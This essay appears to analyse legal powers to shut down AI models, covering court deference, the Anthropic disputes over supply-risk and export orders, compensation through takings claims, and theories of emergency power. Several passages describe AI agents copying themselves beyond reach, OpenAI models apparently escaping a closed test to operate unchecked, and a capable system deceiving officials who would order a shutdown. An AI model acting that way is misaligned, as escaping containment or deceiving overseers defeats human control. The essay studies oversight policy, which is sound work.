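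A judge asked to lift an order must decide how far to trust the official's view of the danger. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that judges should defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The government argued similarly against Anthropic that deference was "at its apex" for predictions about national security, Law & Crime reported. At the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Both judges joined the majority that ruled for him.

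Courts can reasonably defer to an official's prediction about how an adversary or a new model will behave, since the official may know more and nobody can check the prediction yet. They have much less reason to defer on present facts. Whether Anthropic could reach a deployed model was a question about computer systems that the company knew better than the department did, so a judge could question the department's answer while still accepting its expertise in war.

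Glass (2025) finds in *Partisan Emergencies* that courts readily examine how a president uses emergency powers but avoid asking whether an emergency exists or is a pretext. He argues that they should interpret the word "emergency" as they would any other statutory term. Judge Lin did look for a pretext, and concluded that officials wanted to punish the company for criticising them. Just Security groups her ruling with others in which judges found that a national-security reason did not fit the government's actions, which included issuing orders that penalised law firms for their clients.

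Under *Loper Bright*, a court decides for itself what a statute means, although it must respect any discretion that Congress actually gave the agency. Both courts in Anthropic's case interpreted the statutes for themselves, and differences in wording partly explain why they disagreed. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one.

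Lin read section 3252 as aimed at hidden acts such as malicious code, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. As CCIA recounts, the D.C. Circuit majority read "manipulate" in section 4713 to mean only skilful control, so Anthropic's motive did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress was concerned with deceptive sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to narrower threats.

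Thayer (2026), however, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a strong reason for the department to change suppliers but a weaker reason to treat the supplier as a saboteur, and Henderson's reading better fits surrounding words like "sabotage" and "maliciously".

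The broad reading also left the judges less to check. Once the majority read the statute to cover openly stated restrictions, it needed only enough evidence that these restrictions and the contract dispute could make Claude unreliable. So judges who interpret a vague trigger for themselves can still end up deferring to officials. AI developers challenging a shutdown would face the same difficulty if the law let officials act on any "unacceptable risk".

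### What a developer can recover afterwards

If the order has ended and the case is not moot, the court can still declare the order unlawful. Such a ruling makes it harder for officials to use the same power again and may help the developer in disputes with customers over broken contracts. French courts will usually rule on a decision that has had real effects, even if it is no longer in force. In New Caledonia, the annulment came ten months after the block ended.

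A declaration doesn't compensate for the lost business. The Administrative Procedure Act allows suits for relief "other than money damages", and the Supreme Court has made it very hard to sue federal officials personally for violating the Constitution. The main remaining route to compensation is the Fifth Amendment's takings clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Large claims go to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington.

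The closest precedent is *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958). In 1942 the government had ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could move to more important war work. The Supreme Court refused to compensate the mine owners because the government had not occupied the mines or used them itself. A developer ordered to switch off a model likewise keeps the weights, and could expect to be refused compensation too.

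The owner could still argue that the order restricted its property so severely that it amounted to a taking. Courts then weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. In *Tahoe-Sierra v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking. An 18-day shutdown would therefore rarely count as one unless it destroyed the business.

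Emergencies weaken the claim further. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Court denied full compensation to oil companies whose depots in Manila the US Army had blown up before Japanese troops arrived. But in *TrinCo v. United States* (2013), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in takings cases, held that the government can use this defence only if there was an actual emergency and an imminent danger. Forest officials in that case had burned a company's timber while fighting wildfires. A developer with evidence that a bypass was trivial could argue that these conditions were not met.

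Owners who have proved that an order was illegal now have a better chance of seeking compensation for a taking. A taking must be an authorised act, so proving illegality seemed to rule out such a claim. After the Supreme Court ended the CDC's ban on evictions, landlords sued for compensation, and in *Darby Development v. United States* (2024) the Federal Circuit let them proceed because officials had acted within their ordinary duties. Most AI developers would have a weaker claim than the landlords, because the ban made the landlords let other people stay on their property.

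French law allows compensation more readily, at least in principle. In *La Fleurette* (1938), the Conseil d'État awarded compensation to a dairy company after a law banned its substitute for cream. Although the law was valid, the product was not dangerous and the company bore an exceptional loss for the benefit of others. A developer that had to take a harmless model offline as a precaution could make much the same argument.

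### Whether paying makes officials careful or timid

The effect of compensation depends on what officials already have to fear. By the earlier rule, an official who considers both costs in full acts when p, the chance that the threat is real, exceeds C / (C + H), or 29 percent with the figures used before. Now suppose the official feels only a share a of C, the cost of a mistaken shutdown, and a share b of H, the harm from acting late. The threshold becomes

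p > aC / (aC + bH).

If the official takes the full blame for a disaster but feels only a tenth of a developer's losses, the threshold drops to about 4 percent. Making the agency pay those losses in full would bring it back to 29 percent, which is a careful level. But if the official also feels only a tenth of the harm from acting late, perhaps because victims are scattered and cannot sue, full payment would raise the threshold to 80 percent and make the official far too timid.

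Even a large award may have little effect on the agency, because the money usually doesn't come from its own budget. The Judgment Fund, a central US Treasury account, pays most court awards against the federal government. Daryl Levinson argues in *Making Government Pay* (2000) that officials respond more to political consequences than to financial ones, and that compensation may not deter them as it would a company. A published finding that an order was baseless might influence the next official more than an award would.

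Compensation can also change how developers behave. The US Agriculture Department pays farmers for healthy birds it destroys to contain avian influenza, but generally not for birds that have died of the disease, so a farmer who reports an outbreak early loses less. An AI law could similarly compensate a developer that reported an incident promptly and obeyed an order that proved mistaken, and pay nothing to one that hid the incident.

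## The risks of overreach and of delay

Requiring agencies to pay for mistaken shutdowns can make officials more careful, but also slower to order justified ones. Most safeguards in emergency law carry the same risk of delay, and scholars have long disagreed about whether overreach or delay is the greater danger.

### Emergencies that last for decades

Critics of emergency powers often start with the National Emergencies Act, which Congress passed in 1976 to stop presidents from governing under old emergencies. According to *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein 2025), a president who declares a national emergency gains access to powers in 137 provisions of federal law. Some of these provisions let the president shut down communications facilities or freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval.

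In March 2025, 51 national emergencies were in force, the oldest from 1979. Glass reports that the average emergency has lasted about a decade. Each one ends after a year unless the president extends it, so presidents must have renewed the oldest about 45 times. The act also requires Congress to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency. It should have met over 90 times, but before 2019 members had introduced only one resolution to end an emergency. Congress first ended one in 2023, when the president was willing to sign the resolution on COVID-19. A federal appeals court rejected the argument that an emergency should lapse because Congress had never met to consider it.

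These figures overstate the risk for AI orders. Presidents declared 87 emergencies over about 45 years and used 79 of them to impose sanctions on foreigners, and sanctions often last as long as the dispute behind them. But the figures still show that an expiry date is a weak limit if the person who uses the power can also renew it.

Presidents have also begun to use these powers more often in domestic disputes. President Trump declared nine emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, by Goitein's count, while President Biden declared 11 in four years. Somin (2026) reports in *Justice Gorsuch on Abuse of Emergency Powers* that Justice Neil Gorsuch complained in a speech of a situation where "everything is an emergency".

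A time limit may work better if only someone other than the official using the power can extend it. In August 2025 Trump took control of Washington's police under a law that gave him 30 days unless Congress agreed to more. According to Goitein, he said he would declare a national emergency if Congress refused, although none of the 137 powers available in such an emergency covers the police. In the end he let his control lapse.

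### Vague triggers and a disfavoured company

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have not made clear who can order a shutdown, what it covers or when it is justified. They cite a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. Frazier (2026) warns in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* that such fears could make emergency powers seem normal before any emergency occurs. The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this concern by requiring that an incident has already happened, but its loss-of-control category is so broad that a minor malfunction might count as one.

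The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes the most detailed case that the June 2026 order was an abuse. The Commerce Department acted without published criteria or notice, even though a recent executive order had ruled out mandatory licensing of frontier models. According to R Street, the same bypass technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but the department took no action against that model. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models.

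This looks like selective treatment, but the department may have had another reason for it. Officials believed Anthropic's newest models were more capable than its competitors', so the same bypass could have been more dangerous in them. The evidence of motive is also indirect. A California judge found that officials had wanted to punish Anthropic, but her finding concerned the Defense Department's order, not this one.

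R Street's argument about precedent applies regardless of motive. Once one administration has used export controls this way, a later one can use them against any AI company it finds inconvenient. Foreign customers may also decide that American models are too risky to rely on.

### Hospitals and security teams

A mistaken shutdown order harms customers even when officials act in good faith. Ransomware attacks give some idea of the risk to a hospital that suddenly loses its software. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found that deaths rose among Medicare patients who were already in hospital when an attack began. Losing one AI model would usually do far less damage than losing most of a hospital's computers, but the danger would grow if doctors depended on the model and had no backup.

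Withdrawing a model can also leave computer systems less secure, because defenders use it to find flaws before attackers do. R Street reports that a security researcher who had read the findings on Fable said the government had "scored an own goal".

This argument is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's main defence. If weaker models could do everything that worried officials, security teams could have switched to them and lost little. If the teams had no good substitute, the withdrawn models probably had unusual abilities that attackers would also have wanted. Critics can avoid the contradiction by arguing that the reported bypass may have been trivial even if the models were valuable for other uses. In that case, a narrower order would have been the right response to the bypass.

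### What officials can lose by waiting

Delay is most dangerous when a short wait makes the harm permanent. Officials might eventually get a court order to disconnect a data centre, but by then an agent could have copied itself elsewhere, as Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains.

If an agent has a 2 percent chance each hour of copying itself to computers that nobody can identify, the chance that it has escaped is about 11 percent after 6 hours, 38 percent after 24 and 77 percent after 72. A shutdown order issued at hour 72 would probably come too late, however well officials had prepared it.

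Supporters of a federal shutdown power cite an incident in which OpenAI's models operated unchecked on the internet for four days (*AI models are escaping their cages*, Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). For most of the incident, nobody knew whose models they were, so a shutdown power alone would not have helped. The incident is better evidence of the need for faster detection and reporting.

Officials may also hesitate because they expect a lawsuit. In 1985 officials in Stuttgart, Germany, publicly warned that noodles made by Birkel contained spoiled egg. A court found the warning unlawful, and the state paid the company about 13 million marks. German consumer advocates have long blamed this case for officials' reluctance to name suspect foods. This is only one case, and US federal officials have less to fear because they rarely pay damages personally, but they might still delay an order while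 lawyers prepare it for court.

Legislators can also overcorrect. After the pandemic, many US states took emergency powers away from their governors. Schwab (2026) argues in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* that most of these changes stop governors from responding to a crisis rather than making them accountable for how they respond. In a fast AI emergency, officials could still act under a rule that their orders lapse after 48 hours without a judge's approval, but a rule requiring a full hearing before any order would make the power useless.

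Some defenders and critics of emergency powers support similar limits on them. Chachko and Linos's *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security* supports using such powers for more kinds of crisis, provided that courts actively review them and that they expire. Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver, who think many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks" (Legal Theory Blog, *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026), also want short expiry periods and closer court review, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). They disagree with Chachko and Linos mainly about how widely governments should use the powers.

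### The Brown University study

An order also fails if nobody can carry it out in time. In an October 2026 Brown University study, Colgan and colleagues found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI system's power quickly. Heatmap News explains that power grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site whose computers are harming people elsewhere.

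One practical obstacle to a shutdown is finding the right machines. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect. A capable system might also deceive the people who would otherwise order the shutdown.

The study describes cutting the power as "at best a weak backstop" and going to court as the realistic option if companies will not act voluntarily. An official needs a judge to compel an unwilling data-centre operator. An official who gets a court order within six hours may therefore stop the system sooner than one who issues an order of doubtful legality and then has to sue to enforce it.

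The study covers only a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable machines in the United States. It accepts that people might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. It also says that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to other computers faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

They criticise current proposals for focusing on who decides to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. Their main example supports this. A mid-sized firm modifies a licensed model and runs it on rented machines, and the original developer cannot switch it off. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, so an order could reach the developer, which could not obey it, but probably would not reach the firm.

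### Four theories applied to a 24-hour shutdown

Legal scholars developed the main theories of emergency power to address wars and terrorist attacks. These theories can still help with AI because they differ on who should judge an emergency and when.

Posner and Vermeule (2003) argue in *Accommodating Emergencies* that courts should largely defer to the executive in an emergency, and they criticise the view that judges should enforce constitutional rights as strictly then as at other times. Under their theory, a court would uphold a 24-hour shutdown if officials had any rational basis for it. In one version the paper describes, the court first decides whether an emergency exists and defers only if it does. That would work well if an agent were visibly deleting hospital files. In the dispute over Fable 5, however, the two sides disagreed about whether there was an emergency at all, so the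 first step would have decided most of the case.

David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, argues in *The Constitution of Law* (2006) that officials must remain bound by law throughout an emergency. He particularly dislikes "grey holes", where the law provides a procedure that barely restrains anyone. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, likewise resist setting the constitution aside in times of danger. Dyzenhaus's view is compatible with a fast shutdown, but it requires a statute that authorises the order, reasons that someone can test, and a reviewer with real power to end it. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for asking the official who issued the order to reconsider it, which could easily become a grey hole if nobody then went to court.

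Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, takes almost the opposite approach. He fears that stretching the law to fit a crisis leaves it permanently distorted. He thinks that in extreme cases officials should break the law openly and let the public decide afterwards whether to approve or punish them. Not knowing which the public will choose should discourage them from breaking the law lightly. If the critics of the June order are right, the Commerce Department did what Gross warns against by stretching an existing power and leaving a precedent.

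Under Gross's model, an official with no legal authority to order a 24-hour shutdown would tell a data centre to disconnect, admit that the order was illegal and ask the legislature to ratify it. But the official would need a private company to cooperate. The company's lawyers might advise it to refuse an admittedly illegal order, and its customers could bring claims against it if it complied. The model therefore suits acts that officials can carry out themselves much better than it suits AI shutdowns.

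Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, wrote partly in reply to Gross. He worries that once officials make a virtue of breaking the law, they may stir up more panic and rule arbitrarily. He would instead make each extension of an emergency harder to obtain:

| Period | What the emergency needs to continue |
|---|---|
| First week, or two if the legislature is not sitting | The executive's decision alone |
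| Next two or three months | A majority of the legislature |
| Following two months | 60 percent |
| Two months after that | 70 percent |
| Any later period | 80 percent |

Under Ackerman's scheme, a 24-hour shutdown would end before the first vote in Congress. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have needed a majority by 19 June if Congress was sitting, or by 26 June if it was not. But Ackerman designed the scheme for a national state of emergency, and legislators are badly placed to judge one company's software. A judge could apply the same idea to a single order by requiring stronger proof over time.

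Ackerman also draws on the Roman Republic, which let its two chief magistrates appoint a dictator in a crisis. Neither could appoint himself, and the dictator served for at most six months. Rome appointed about 90 dictators over 300 years, and none exceeded the limit. Ackerman thinks the office would not suit a modern state, but an AI law could easily copy the separation of roles. The official who issues an order should not decide whether to renew it.

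All four theories can allow officials to shut down a dangerous system for a day. They differ mainly over what officials must do to keep it offline longer, which suggests that legislators should focus mostly on the rules for extending a shutdown beyond the first day.

### Whether review slows officials down

Prior review delays an order by at least the time the judge takes, but later review slows officials only if they spend time preparing for it. Courts did not cause the long delays in the Medicare breach, the attack on Hugging Face or the suspension of Cruise. These cases are limited evidence, since no official in them had to wait for a judge.

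Rules can even help people act faster. Stephen Holmes (2009), in *In Case of Emergency*, points out that people trained for emergencies follow rules written in advance. Airline passengers, for example, are told to put on their own oxygen masks before helping their children, so they don't have to work out the right order while the cabin loses pressure. Holmes thinks executives also make better choices in a crisis when rules bind them. Posner, in *Deference to the executive in the United States after September 11*, presents this argument as one of the main criticisms of deference.

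The comparison with aviation works only if emergencies resemble one another. Aircraft cabins lose pressure in much the same way each time, but nobody can write complete instructions for a kind of AI failure that has never occurred. A law can still settle in advance whom to call, which judge is on duty and what an application must contain, because those steps don't depend on what the system has done.

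### Whether courts correct mistakes or endorse them

According to the Brennan Center's *Foolish Deference*, the deference theory depends on the claim that courts make more mistakes in a crisis than at other times, but executives do not. The Brennan Center doubts that the theory, which assumes rational actors, describes how governments behave.

Ackerman explains how courts can mistakenly approve harsh measures during a crisis and then regret it for decades. After *Korematsu* (1944), the decision on the exclusion of Japanese Americans, President Ford did not symbolically rescind the original order until 1976, and Congress did not grant compensation until 1988. The Supreme Court declared the decision wrong only in 2018. Such late regret does not help a developer whose model has been offline for a week.

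Courts can also act quickly against a president. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown* on 2 June, 55 days later.

In *Korematsu*, the Supreme Court accepted the military's assessment of a danger, while in *Youngstown* it decided whether the president had the power he claimed. Courts also blocked the pandemic eviction ban because the government lacked the authority to impose it. A court is therefore more likely to block an AI shutdown order that exceeds a statute than one based on a mistaken prediction. A vague statute removes much of this protection, because almost any order will fall within it.

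Judges can also help by deciding when an emergency has ended. *Holmes on Emergencies*, about Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, describes an approach in which government can do almost anything during a real emergency, but judges declare it over as soon as possible and cancel the powers that came with it. Such broad powers would give officials too much freedom over AI, but having judges cancel them would be useful when an emergency has a recognisable end, such as when a hospital has changed every stolen password.

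### Which error is easier to reverse

The harm from a mistaken 24-hour shutdown is usually easier to reverse than the harm from waiting a day to stop a dangerous agent. Engineers can switch a model back on, but they cannot recover a copy they cannot find or make stolen data secret again. A shutdown can also do permanent harm, for example if a patient dies because a hospital has lost a tool it needs. Delay can be harmless, as it would have been by the time Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach.

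The comparison changes if the shutdown continues. Suppose officials issue ten mistaken orders, each meant to last 24 hours. Nine end on time, but officials keep renewing the tenth for a year. The nine cause 216 hours of downtime and the tenth causes 8,760, or about 98 percent of the total. In that example, preventing the long renewal matters much more than preventing mistakes on the first day.

Precedents are harder still to reverse. Anthropic got its models back after 18 days, but the Commerce Department still claims the power it used.

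### Signs that a system is making one error too often

An observer cannot tell from the number of shutdowns whether a government acts too readily or too slowly, because nobody knows how many there should have been. Some patterns are more informative:

| Sign | Likely error | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials renew orders without new evidence | Overreach | Tests of the model take longer than the order lasts | Whether tests began on the first day |
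| Officials withdraw orders just before hearings | Overreach | The developer has fixed the problem | Whether the fix came first, and whether a similar order follows |
| Officials have never rehearsed a shutdown | Delay | The power is new | How long a practice shutdown takes |
| Officials learn of incidents months later | Delay | The agent hid what it did | When the developer first knew |

A single withdrawal is weak evidence that officials were avoiding judges. The order against Fable 5 ended a week after Legion sued, but Anthropic had also built a new filter by then, which may have been the reason. A pattern across many orders would be more convincing. Suppose officials withdraw 20 orders, each in the ten days before its scheduled hearing. If the hearings had no influence, about two withdrawals should fall on the last day. Ten on that day would strongly suggest that officials were avoiding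 judges.

A shutdown power that has never been rehearsed can be a sign of both overreach and delay. Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president shut down facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a state or threat of war. Healy (2024) told a Senate committee that some people call it a potential "kill switch" for the internet. No president has used it that way. Critics can reasonably fear such a broad power, and officials who needed it could not be sure it would work. A yearly exercise on a test system would show how long each step takes and which customers would lose service.

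Late discovery is easier to measure, provided developers must record when they first learned of an incident. If the developer knew for weeks before telling anyone, the reporting rules need to change. If the developer also learned of it late, it needs better monitoring.

A government can overreach against one system while acting too late against another, because it can act quickly only against systems it knows about. The Commerce Department sent its letter about Fable 5 on 12 June 2026. OpenAI's agents had first written a file to a platform outside their closed test 17 days earlier, and OpenAI had not yet noticed.
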